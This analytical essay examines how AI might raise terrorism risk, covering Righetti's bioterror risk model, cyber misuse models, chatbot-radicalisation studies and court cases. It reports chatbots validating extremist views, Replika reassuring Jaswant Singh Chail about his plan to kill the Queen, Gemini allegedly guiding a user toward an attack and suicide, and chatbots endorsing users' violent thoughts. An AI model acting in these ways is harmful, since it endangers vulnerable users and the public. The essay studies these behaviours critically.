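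Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies state their thresholds for misuse as expected harm, calculated from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. The effect of AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, and AI may change any of the three factors. For cyber attacks, they use illustrative values in which AI increases the number of attacks and, for some types, the chance of success. For biological attacks, which could kill the most people, they use the same equation but have not yet proposed a numerical threshold because they consider the evidence too thin.

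### Righetti's six factors

Righetti does put numbers on the biological case. His model multiplies six factors:

Expected deaths per year = number of people × share able to do the laboratory work × share able to overcome practical obstacles × radicalisation rate × chance that an attack causes an epidemic × deaths in the epidemic

The first three factors give the number of people who could carry out an attack if they tried, though almost none of them ever would. He estimates that there are 89,000 such people worldwide, with a 90% credible interval of 23,000 to 405,000. An epidemic here means one that causes at least 10,000 deaths.

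In his main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed at the laboratory task from 1% to 11%, and an expert panel judges that AI helps graduates draw up satisfactory plans. He makes smaller or less direct adjustments for the other groups. He leaves the share who overcome practical obstacles unchanged, reasoning that better planning would roughly offset the lower average ability of the many new people who pass the laboratory stage.

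| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to do the laboratory work | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Able to overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Number per million who try each year | 0.3, unchanged | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

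In Righetti's simulation, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, while the chance that an attack causes an epidemic stays at 20%. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The last row of the table shows a change in motive. Righetti doubles the radicalisation rate for everyone without a doctorate. He explains in a footnote that more people might be willing to try if they know that AI greatly increases their chance of success. He does not explain why he chose a doubling rather than a smaller or larger increase. He also leaves the rate for biologists unchanged, although their chance of success in the laboratory doubles too.

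In his abstract, he attributes the increase in risk to the new capabilities and doesn't mention the doubling. He discusses it later, writing that the combination of greater ability and greater willingness helped drive his large estimates.

The doubling represents people who already wanted to attack (latent demand) rather than people whom AI led to want to (induced demand). Righetti notes that an analyst could consider whether AI makes bioterrorism more salient, but includes no effect of conversation on what people want.

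### The scenario with and without the doubling

The rounded figures in the table are enough to separate the two changes. For graduates in the full AI scenario, the calculation is:

20 million × 11% × 33% × 0.06 per million ≈ 0.044 attacks a year

That is about 44 attacks per 1,000 years. The same calculation for each group gives the following results, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| Attacks per 1,000 years | Before AI | With AI, same share try | With AI, share doubled |
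|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Graduates | 2.0 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Others | 0.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Total | 8.7 | 40.4 | 68.8 |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.17% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Greater capability alone multiplies the risk by 4.7, and doubling the share of people who try multiplies it by a further 1.7. Holding that share constant removes nearly half of the total increase, 0.57 of 1.2 percentage points. The doubling adds this much only because the new capabilities mean many more people could succeed. Without them, it would have added about 0.05 points.

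The table also shows why risk rises less than the number of capable people. Before AI, biologists with doctorates account for 70% of the risk because Righetti gives them by far the highest radicalisation rate. With AI, their capability only doubles. Nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups in which he expects far fewer to try.

These results differ from the simulated 0.15% and 1.05% for two reasons. The first is that Righetti's summary table gives 33% for people without doctorates who overcome practical obstacles, while the body of the report gives 26%. (The summary also labels this row as the share "caught or stopped", although the model uses it as a success rate.) With 26%, the three risks become 0.16%, 0.7% and 1.1%.

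The other reason is that the simulation reports a median, which need not equal the product of the central values. For example, Righetti's central estimate that 1% of graduates could do the laboratory work is above the logarithmic midpoint (about 0.6%) of his 0.1–4% range. Multiplying central values like this one tends to overshoot the median, while adding the medians for different groups tends to undershoot the median of their total. His medians for attacks by the three groups before AI add up to 0.5% a year, but the median for their total is 1%, because a very high value for any one group is enough to make the total high.

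The ratio between the last two columns is therefore more useful than their exact values. Applying it to the simulated figures suggests a yearly risk of about 0.6% without the doubling, and roughly 8,000 expected deaths instead of 14,000. The increase over the baseline would be about 6,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000. That would still fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which Righetti quotes as including the death or grave injury of thousands of people. But a decision-maker comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it might prevent would estimate half the benefit.

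Other assumptions about motive would change the result much more. The next table keeps the scenario's capabilities fixed and varies only the share of people without doctorates who attempt an attack.

| Share who try, compared with before AI | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.5% |
| The same | 0.8% |
| Twice, as in the scenario | 1.4% |
| Five times | 3.1% |
| Ten times | 5.9% |

The tenfold case is roughly what would happen if attempts rose in proportion to the chance of success in the laboratory, which rises ten- or elevenfold for these groups. If an AI system instead made people half as likely to try, the risk would still be about three times the baseline, because so many more of those who did try could succeed.

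Righetti ran a similar test on graduates alone, before considering any AI scenario. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he only raised the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, and were at most 33,000 when he only set the radicalisation rate to one per million. Making both changes produced more than 100,000. He warns that ignoring such combinations could lead to a large underestimate.

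Righetti's reviewers disagreed about whether to change the rate. One considered raising it for the AI scenario but decided this was "too speculative" because the range was already so uncertain. Another expected more people to try in every group, with the largest increase among science graduates. The median specialist thought the scenario would raise the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.6%, a smaller increase than Righetti's. The difference reflects lower estimates of capability as well as any doubts about motive.

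Righetti's second scenario adds AI that helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The chance that an attack causes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the central estimate of deaths in an epidemic quadruples, but the radicalisation rates are the same as in the first scenario. If people are attracted by a better chance of success, this weapon should attract more of them, though it might also repel some who fear for their own supporters.

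### Models in which the number of attempts can change

Cybercrime researchers have gone further in letting the number of attempted attacks vary. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each has separate factors for the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. For one model, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how each factor would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of hacking skill, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. AI systems playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

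In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time raised the total risk. No single factor was the main cause across the models. The numbers of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed. If that is right, a model that let only the chance of success change would have missed part of the increase. However, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and most of those figures came from simulated experts.

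The specialists also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Demand was therefore among the hardest parts to estimate, even for a crime with many thousands of recorded cases a year. The AI systems generally predicted smaller increases in these quantities than the specialists did.

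Applying these results to mass killing would be risky. Many cybercriminals want money, so cheaper and more reliable attacks give them an obvious reason to attack more often, which someone planning a massacre doesn't have. The cyber models also link the number of attackers to what AI can do. That can account for people who turn to crime because it has become easier, but a hacking test doesn't measure whether a chatbot persuades anyone to become a criminal.

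Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether AI would change the rate of attempts at catastrophic terrorism. They multiply attempt rate, success rate and severity, and judge the likely direction of change in each but not its size. They think AI help with planning would likely raise both the attempt rate and the success rate if terrorists gain access to sufficiently capable systems. They think skills spreading from war zones are unlikely to increase attempts but would probably make them more successful.

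Kempkey and colleagues expect more attempts mostly because, they argue, AI would lower barriers and expand the pool of capable people. They count this expansion as a rise in the attempt rate. Righetti's model includes the same expansion in the laboratory success rate, and attempts rise only if more people choose to try. An analyst who combined a higher attempt rate from one model with a higher success rate from the other could count the same newly capable people twice.

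### Why analysts hold motive fixed

The main argument for holding motive constant is that companies can test capability before they release an AI model, and they can repeat the test and outsiders can check it. Nobody could run an equivalent test of willingness to start an epidemic. Even at the high rate Righetti adopts for graduates, researchers would have to follow about 33 million graduates for a year to expect one attempt, and many more to detect a doubling of the rate. A company that based its threshold on motive could also choose a low estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, and so declare a dangerous model safe.

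A constant rate of attempts also matters less when comparing two models or two safeguards. If everyone belonged to one group and AI had no effect on willingness, the rate would cancel out. A model that made success five times as likely would then make successful attacks five times as frequent, however rare they were before.

With several groups, though, the differences between their rates still matter. If Righetti's three groups had equal radicalisation rates, the new capabilities in his scenario would multiply the risk by 9.4 instead of 4.7. The cancellation also gives only the relative change in risk. Five times a negligible risk may still be negligible, so anyone deciding how much a safeguard is worth also needs the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds on related grounds, arguing that a company that never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards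 reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

Leaving motive out of a forecast also means predicting that AI will not change people's motives. That may be a sensible starting point, since inventing a large increase is no more rigorous than assuming none. But assuming no increase is still a judgement, and readers are less likely to notice it than an explicit estimate.

### How attackers respond to feasibility

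Attackers' choices depend on their circumstances. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, criticised the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk for treating terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities. The council's committee argued that the department should instead model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe a country's defences and choose what best serves their aims.

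The same reasoning applies when AI makes an attack easier. According to Righetti, someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success seems less likely to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20% chance. The history of terrorism gives this some support. Aum Shinrikyo gave up on biological weapons after several failed attempts and turned to nerve gas, still wanting to kill. Al-Qaeda at first doubted the plan for 9/11 because of its scale and complexity, but went ahead anyway.

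A new method can spread quickly among people who are already violent. Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 the next year and 233 the year after that. In the first six months of 2023 they carried out another 260. The cartels needed no persuading to use violence. They also have money, members and a continuing war to fight, which a lone attacker lacks, and some of the drone attacks probably replaced shootings or bombings. The increase is good evidence that violent groups adopt methods that become practical, but weak evidence about how many individuals would attempt a mass killing.

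Models that treat attackers as careful planners can also overstate how much they would respond to greater capability. Righetti notes that many sources describe terrorists as poor strategists, and lone attackers tend to choose simple plots. Someone who acts on a grievance or a wish for fame may never compare how likely different weapons are to work.

Righetti's reason for doubling the rate also depends on people knowing that AI would help them. They could learn this from test results and company announcements, so a public statement that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold might encourage a few attempts. There is no good evidence that this has happened, and such statements help governments and other companies prepare. Attempts could also lag far behind capability if few potential attackers realise what AI can do.

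## Whether conversations with AI can radicalise people

Conversations with AI could induce demand for attacks by giving people a hatred or a cause they did not have before. Terrorism researchers have described how this could happen, testers have recorded how chatbots respond to extremist views, and psychologists have measured how much a conversation changes people's beliefs. Nobody has yet measured whether such conversations make anyone violent.

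### How a closed loop would work

In the proposed mechanism, a chatbot radicalises someone by repeatedly agreeing with them in private. Suppose someone who has lost a job tells a chatbot that immigrants are to blame. Because its training favours agreement, the chatbot treats this explanation as true. The person then takes it for granted and goes a little further in the next message, and the chatbot's reply builds on the unchallenged claim. After weeks of this, the person may hold a much harsher view without having heard any objection.

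In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, call this a closed loop (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). They contrast it with social media, where other people may disagree or enforce a community's norms.

Michael Varga, who designs training for American counterterrorism officers, adds two effects in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026). Users may grow attached to a chatbot and trust it as they would a friend. They may also mistake the resulting beliefs for their own conclusions, because the chatbot repeats their language and reasoning. Programmes that help people leave extremism usually try to discredit a recruiter or a group, but in these cases there would be no recruiter or group to discredit. Varga acknowledges that parts of his account extend older ideas about radicalisation to chatbots without direct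 evidence. He also has a professional interest in the problem, having developed a product that monitors conversations with AI for signs of radicalisation.

Chatbots do tend to agree with users, as the mechanism requires. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times as likely to respond affirmatively as critically, although most of those conversations were presumably about harmless subjects. The weakest step in the mechanism is the assumption that nobody else objects. Most chatbot users also talk to relatives, friends and colleagues, so the mechanism fits isolated people best. But isolated people may be at greater risk of radicalisation for other reasons. If they also use chatbots more than others do, heavy use and extremism would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

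### Hall's warning and Allen's critique

Jonathan Hall KC, the barrister who reviews Britain's terrorism laws and reports to Parliament, gave the best-known warning in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025). He feared that "terrorist chatbots", which would be patient, friendly and always available, could radicalise lonely, unhappy people who were already drawn to nihilism or extreme answers. Hall found that some existing chatbots, which their makers presented as fun or satire, would promote terrorism. He also thought the popularity of sexual chatbots suggested that terrorist chatbots could become a new route to radicalisation.

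Hall qualified this warning heavily. He pointed out that a chatbot's output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, and that one imitating Osama bin Laden will also provide a recipe for lemon sponge if asked. He knew of no chatbot built to radicalise people, and of only one case worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan with its user.

Hall was partly concerned about a gap in the law. Britain's offences of encouraging terrorism require an audience, and a private conversation with a chatbot reaches no one but the user. Someone who built a chatbot to radicalise lone users might therefore commit no terrorism offence. Hall suggested a new offence of making or supplying a program designed to stir up hatred, though he conceded there was little evidence that the problem already existed.

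The extremism researcher Kye Allen accepts that the danger is possible but thinks the evidence for it is weak. In *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025), he notes that Hall's tests included a user-created character on Character.ai, a supposed Islamic State commander, that someone had apparently made as a joke. Allen also doubts the comparison with sexual chatbots, since people who want a romance with a chatbot have not shown any interest in being recruited by one. Until recruiting chatbots can approach people, users have to look for one and keep talking to it, and the platform or the police may remove it first.

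Allen finds better support for Hall's view in ordinary crime. Fraudsters and hackers have already built chatbots for their own purposes, and a capable terrorist organisation could do the same. The FBI's director told senators in September 2025 that people in nihilistic online communities were releasing chatbots, but Allen is cautious about this claim because no details of any investigation are public.

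In a second article, *You Talkin’ to Me?* (2025), Allen argues that an ordinary chatbot is the more likely danger in the near term. By flattering a vulnerable user, it could confirm their delusions or violent fantasies, even though nobody designed it to. He compares this with the film *Taxi Driver*, which helped inspire one of its many viewers to shoot President Reagan. Allen thinks a chatbot is far more likely than a film to radicalise someone because it adapts to each user, though he expects such cases to be exceedingly rare. He gives no numbers. The comparison also suggests caution in blaming a chatbot for any individual case, because someone as obsessed as Reagan's attacker might have fixed on something else.

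The danger from a chatbot built to recruit people would depend on how far it could move them towards a belief its maker had chosen, while the danger from ordinary chatbots depends on how they respond when users express extreme views.

### How chatbots respond to extremist views

Dukić and colleagues tested those responses with funding from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They chose six general-purpose chatbots, three AI companions marketed for friendship or romance, and Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab.

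Two analysts posed as users and held separate conversations with each system about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject they simulated users at three phases of radicalisation: one who was curious about extremist ideas, one who already held them and one who wanted to act on them. There were 180 conversations of ten prompts each, which produced 1,800 responses. The analysts scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). A score of 4 meant the response clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility, and scores of 4 and 5 were counted as high risk.

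| System | Type | Average score | High-risk responses out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
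| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Of the 1,620 responses from the nine mainstream systems, 54 (one in 30) were high-risk, and two-thirds of those came from Nomi and Gemini. More than half of the mainstream responses challenged or redirected the user, while about a fifth accepted the user's claims without objection. None of the systems encouraged violence, and even Arya argued against it. However, 12 high-risk responses were vague about violence or treated it as a possible outcome.

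Average scores for mainstream systems barely differed between the three kinds of hatred or the three phases. The systems therefore opposed users who talked about taking action no more firmly than users who were merely curious.

About one in 30 responses was high-risk, but each conversation had ten responses, so the share of conversations with at least one high-risk response was higher. The 54 high-risk responses came from between 10 and 54 of the 162 mainstream conversations (6% to 33%), depending on how many occurred in the same conversation.

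The average mainstream score rose from 1.6 for the first response to 2.1 for the tenth. Even 2.1 is close to the study's definition of low risk, which is mild engagement without endorsement. The change varied widely between chatbots. Claude's score stayed the same, while Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, enough to account for about a third of the overall rise. In some conversations Nomi rejected extremist claims at first but had adopted them by the tenth response, as the closed-loop account predicts.

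The analysts may have caused some of the rise. After two standard opening prompts, they chose their own follow-ups and pressed harder where they noticed a system validating harmful ideas, so later prompts may have been more difficult for the systems that were already doing badly. The researchers also configured the companions' characters to be "edgy", loyal and free of judgement, which may have widened the gap between companions (2.0 on average) and general-purpose chatbots (1.5).

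The larger limitation is that the study measured what chatbots wrote to researchers, not how the responses affected readers. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data linking such conversations to real-world action. Arya's responses were by far the worst, but people who choose a chatbot from a far-right network probably share many of its views already. A much milder chatbot with many more users could change more minds.

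### How far a conversation changes beliefs

Experiments on people offer better evidence of what a chatbot built to recruit people might achieve. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

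| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The chatbots were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them, and GPT-4o's standard safeguards made little difference. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

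Some people's beliefs changed much more than the average. In the first experiment, about 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards a theory that the chatbot promoted, while 16% moved that far away from one that it disputed. In the second experiment, one participant's belief in a theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, and the participant began to call for people to stand up to those in power. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, their belief fell to 10.

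A chatbot's usual behaviour is a poor guide to what it can do for someone who wants to mislead people. Claude had the lowest risk score in the ISD tests, but when the researchers told a different Claude model to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it raised belief in the theory more than any other system here.

It is unclear how long the new beliefs would have lasted, because Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims straight after each conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell to about six points below its starting level, so the new beliefs were easy to reverse immediately. But in the loop that worries Hall, no correction arrives, and the experiments did not test that.

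Experiments that used AI to reduce conspiracy beliefs provide some evidence on durability. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Conversations lasting about seven minutes reduced belief by 7 points out of 100 compared with conversations about whether cats or dogs make better companions, and by about 6 points compared with a list of facts.

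The follow-up results were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, 270 of the participants answered questions about a second attempt on Trump's life. Those who had debated the first attempt with a chatbot had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about the second. A month after the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered similar questions about a shooting at a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. Those who had the earlier conversation scored about 3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who returned.

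The Kirk experiment also included four questions about support for political violence, threats and online harassment. Average support was 12 out of 100 both for people who had discussed the conspiracy theory with the chatbot and for those who had discussed pets. The conversations about the conspiracy theory clearly changed what people believed about a political killing, but had no measurable effect on their support for violence. Costello and colleagues suggest that support may already have been too low to fall much further. An experiment that tried to raise support would avoid this problem but would be hard to justify ethically.

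In all these experiments the researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Research on sycophancy comes closer to ordinary use, because the chatbot sides with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 804 people considered a personal dispute where outside readers thought they would be in the wrong. People who read a flattering response rated themselves as more in the right than people who read one that agreed with the outside readers. The effect was about half as large (1.03 compared with 2.07) when participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation.

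This is the most direct support for the second step of the closed loop, in which a chatbot accepts a grievance and the user becomes more certain of it. Allen cites a related finding from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025). But a person who feels more justified in a quarrel with a friend is very far from hating a whole group of people.

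Chatbots that surprise their users may reduce political polarisation. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot posed as a supporter of one political party and either disagreed with people who supported that party or agreed with people who supported the other.

### From changed opinions to rare violence

The people in these experiments were very different from likely attackers. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure about a theory, which excluded anyone with a settled hatred. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. These results don't suggest that people with strong political views are especially easy to persuade, but a sample of undecided people probably contained few extremists.

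Even among ordinary participants, a change of belief did not reliably change what people were willing to do. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by about 9 percentage points after Claude or Grok had promoted it, and by 4 after Gemini had. None of these increases was statistically significant, although belief had risen by 16 to 23 points. A change of belief should be far less likely to lead to violence than to a social media post.

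No experiment of this size could detect an effect on violence directly. Even if all 3,996 participants had been extremists, the highest annual rate in Righetti's range, one in 6,000, would imply less than one violent act a year.

Some researchers avoid the ethical problem by experimenting on AI agents instead of people. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), after about ten turns of persuasion by another agent, agents were slightly more supportive of violent protest than a control group. There is no good reason to assume that people would respond in the same way.

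Even a small average shift in a whole population can greatly increase the number of people at its extreme. Suppose willingness to attack followed a bell curve, and one person in a million was willing enough to try. Moving everyone towards violence by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise that number to about 1.6 in a million. Moving everyone by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly the effect that conversations had on belief in the Trump and Kirk experiments, would raise it to nearly six in a million.

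That calculation assumes that willingness to attack changes as much as belief does, and that conversations affect the most dangerous people as much as everyone else. The Kirk experiment gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, and nobody has tested the second. Attempts might not rise at all if chatbots mainly influence undecided people who would never hurt anyone, but attempts could rise, even if average opinion stayed the same, if chatbots have an unusually strong effect on a few isolated and angry people. The experiments support the claim that chatbots could increase the number of people with extreme opinions, but they don't show how many more people would attempt an attack.

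AI companies could learn more by studying changes to their own products. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after concerns that its agreeableness was reinforcing harmful beliefs, as Dukić and colleagues note. For users who had already expressed extremist or violent views, the company could check whether those views hardened faster while that version was in use. The comparison would measure what people wrote, not what they did, but it would include long conversations and very unusual people, which the experiments leave out.

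## Encouragement from chatbots to people already considering violence

Some people who want to attack never try, because they fear death or prison, doubt that the plan is right, or feel ashamed of it. A chatbot that weakened these restraints could make such a person more likely to try without giving them any new hatred. The sycophancy experiments involved ordinary people in personal disputes, so the evidence on people with violent plans has to come from court cases and a small collection of chat logs.

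### Jaswant Singh Chail

Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the order of events.

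| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, and applies for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 5 December | He tells the chatbot he is an assassin and asks if it still thinks he is a good person and still loves him |
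| 11 December | He says he will probably die, and the chatbot replies that his purpose is to live |
| 13 December | He asks if he is mad, delusional or insecure, and the chatbot says it does not think so |
| 17 December | He says his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | He asks about acting sooner than planned, and the chatbot reassures him |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day. The chatbot says it would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |

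Chail had been planning the attack for most of a year, and had owned the weapon for three weeks, before he first used Replika. The chatbot cannot have given him the idea, so at most it affected whether he went through with it.

He sought relief from shame by asking the chatbot if he was still a good person, and from doubt by asking if he was mad. The promise of a reunion after death may have made him less afraid of dying, and he later told a psychiatrist that it was quite a big motivation. The Business Journal reports that the chatbot answered "I'm impressed" when he said he was an assassin, and called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise".

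The same chatbot may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police two months later that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he had remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and had decided to give himself up. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

The court heard six days of evidence about Chail's mental state. Two psychiatrists who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic, meaning he had lost touch with reality. A psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution disagreed, describing a lonely, angry young man with at most moderate depression who could still recognise that he was talking to a program.

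Hilliard concluded that Chail became psychotic in September at the earliest, and that by Christmas Day he was psychotic and believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But Chail had formed the plan while he was well, so Hilliard held him significantly responsible. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, with treatment in hospital first.

One of the Broadmoor psychiatrists thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist, who rejected the diagnosis of psychosis, also thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have strengthened Chail's intentions. Their agreement is good evidence that the encouragement was real, but it does not show that Chail would have stayed at home without it. Since childhood he had also experienced, or imagined, three male figures, and he said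 they too had told him he was on the right path.

Chail was trying to kill one person, so his case concerns willingness to kill rather than a wish for mass deaths. He wrote that when he was much younger he had planned to kill guards and as many of the royal family as he could, but had since become "more merciful". This change came before he had the chatbot.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, who had killed himself the previous October at age 36. According to Fortune (2026), the lawsuit's central allegation is that Google's chatbot, Gemini, guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. The account that follows comes from the family, not from a court's findings.

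According to the complaint, as quoted by the Miami Herald, Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was conscious and in love with him, and that he was to lead a war to free it from captivity. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* dates the alleged armed "missions" to between 29 September and 1 October 2025. They allegedly included a mass-casualty event involving a humanoid robot. The complaint says he gave up when a lorry he was waiting for never arrived. Gemini then allegedly encouraged him to kill himself, and he died on 2 October.

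Chail already had a plan when he began talking to his chatbot about it. If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas got both his motive and his plan from his chatbot, which would make his case induced demand rather than encouragement. The cases look similar because both men were in love with a chatbot and expected to join it after death, but the distinction depends on what each man wanted beforehand. Gavalas's full conversations and medical history could show whether he already had violent or delusional ideas. Lawyers write a complaint to win a case, so they have no reason to dwell on such ideas.

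The alleged preparations lasted about three days, far less than the month Righetti requires to count something as an attempt at an epidemic weapon. That threshold suits laboratory work, but it would exclude an attack like this one.

The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times for sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm, but that nobody reviewed the conversations. Google disputes this, according to BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot*.

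### Violent thoughts in real chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of such conversations, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the logs of 19 people who had shown signs of delusion and who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred some of the others. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

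An AI model labelled every message using 28 categories, such as a user expressing violent thoughts or a chatbot discouraging them. It labelled 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts towards others. Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82. They also confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm.

Moore and colleagues then looked at what the chatbot wrote in the next few messages.

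| Response within three messages | After violent thoughts | After suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 60% | 66% |
| Discouraged the act | 17% | 56% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 33% | 10% |

On these figures, chatbots discouraged suicide much more reliably than they discouraged killing. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot approved of the violence but put it off, suggesting that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

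The 33% figure is quite uncertain because the paper also gives a much lower one. The introduction and a chart give 33%, but the main text gives 17% as the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence. The chart has a figure close to 17% for discouraging violence, so the number in the main text may be there by mistake.

The accuracy of the labels is a bigger problem. The researchers checked every violent message from a user, but only a sample of the chatbots' replies. A majority of human raters agreed with the AI model on only three of ten messages it had labelled as facilitating violence, and three of ten it had labelled as discouraging it. If the labels were equally unreliable straight after a violent message, the true rates would be nearer 10% for encouragement and 5% for discouragement. The labels were probably more reliable there, because the user really was talking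 about violence, but samples of ten are too small to tell by how much.

Only two of the 19 users wrote more than four of the 82 messages each, so the percentages may also mostly describe one or two long conversations. Across all the logs, the AI model labelled 690 chatbot messages as discouraging violence and 179 as facilitating it, which reverses the ratio in the table. The study is good evidence that chatbots sometimes endorse a user's violent plans in long conversations, but poor evidence of how often they do so.

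Judging from the logs, attachment to a chatbot can become part of a motive. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Users who thought their chatbots were conscious worried that companies would erase the chatbots. Moore and colleagues had the impression that this worry fuelled delusions about AI developers. In one such delusion, which could hardly have existed without the chatbot, a user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die.

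A second analysis of the logs, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), examined whether users and chatbots influenced each other. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, although with so many messages even a weak influence would be statistically significant. The analysis also covered delusions in general, most of which were about nonviolent matters such as new theories of physics.

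### Tests with simulated attackers

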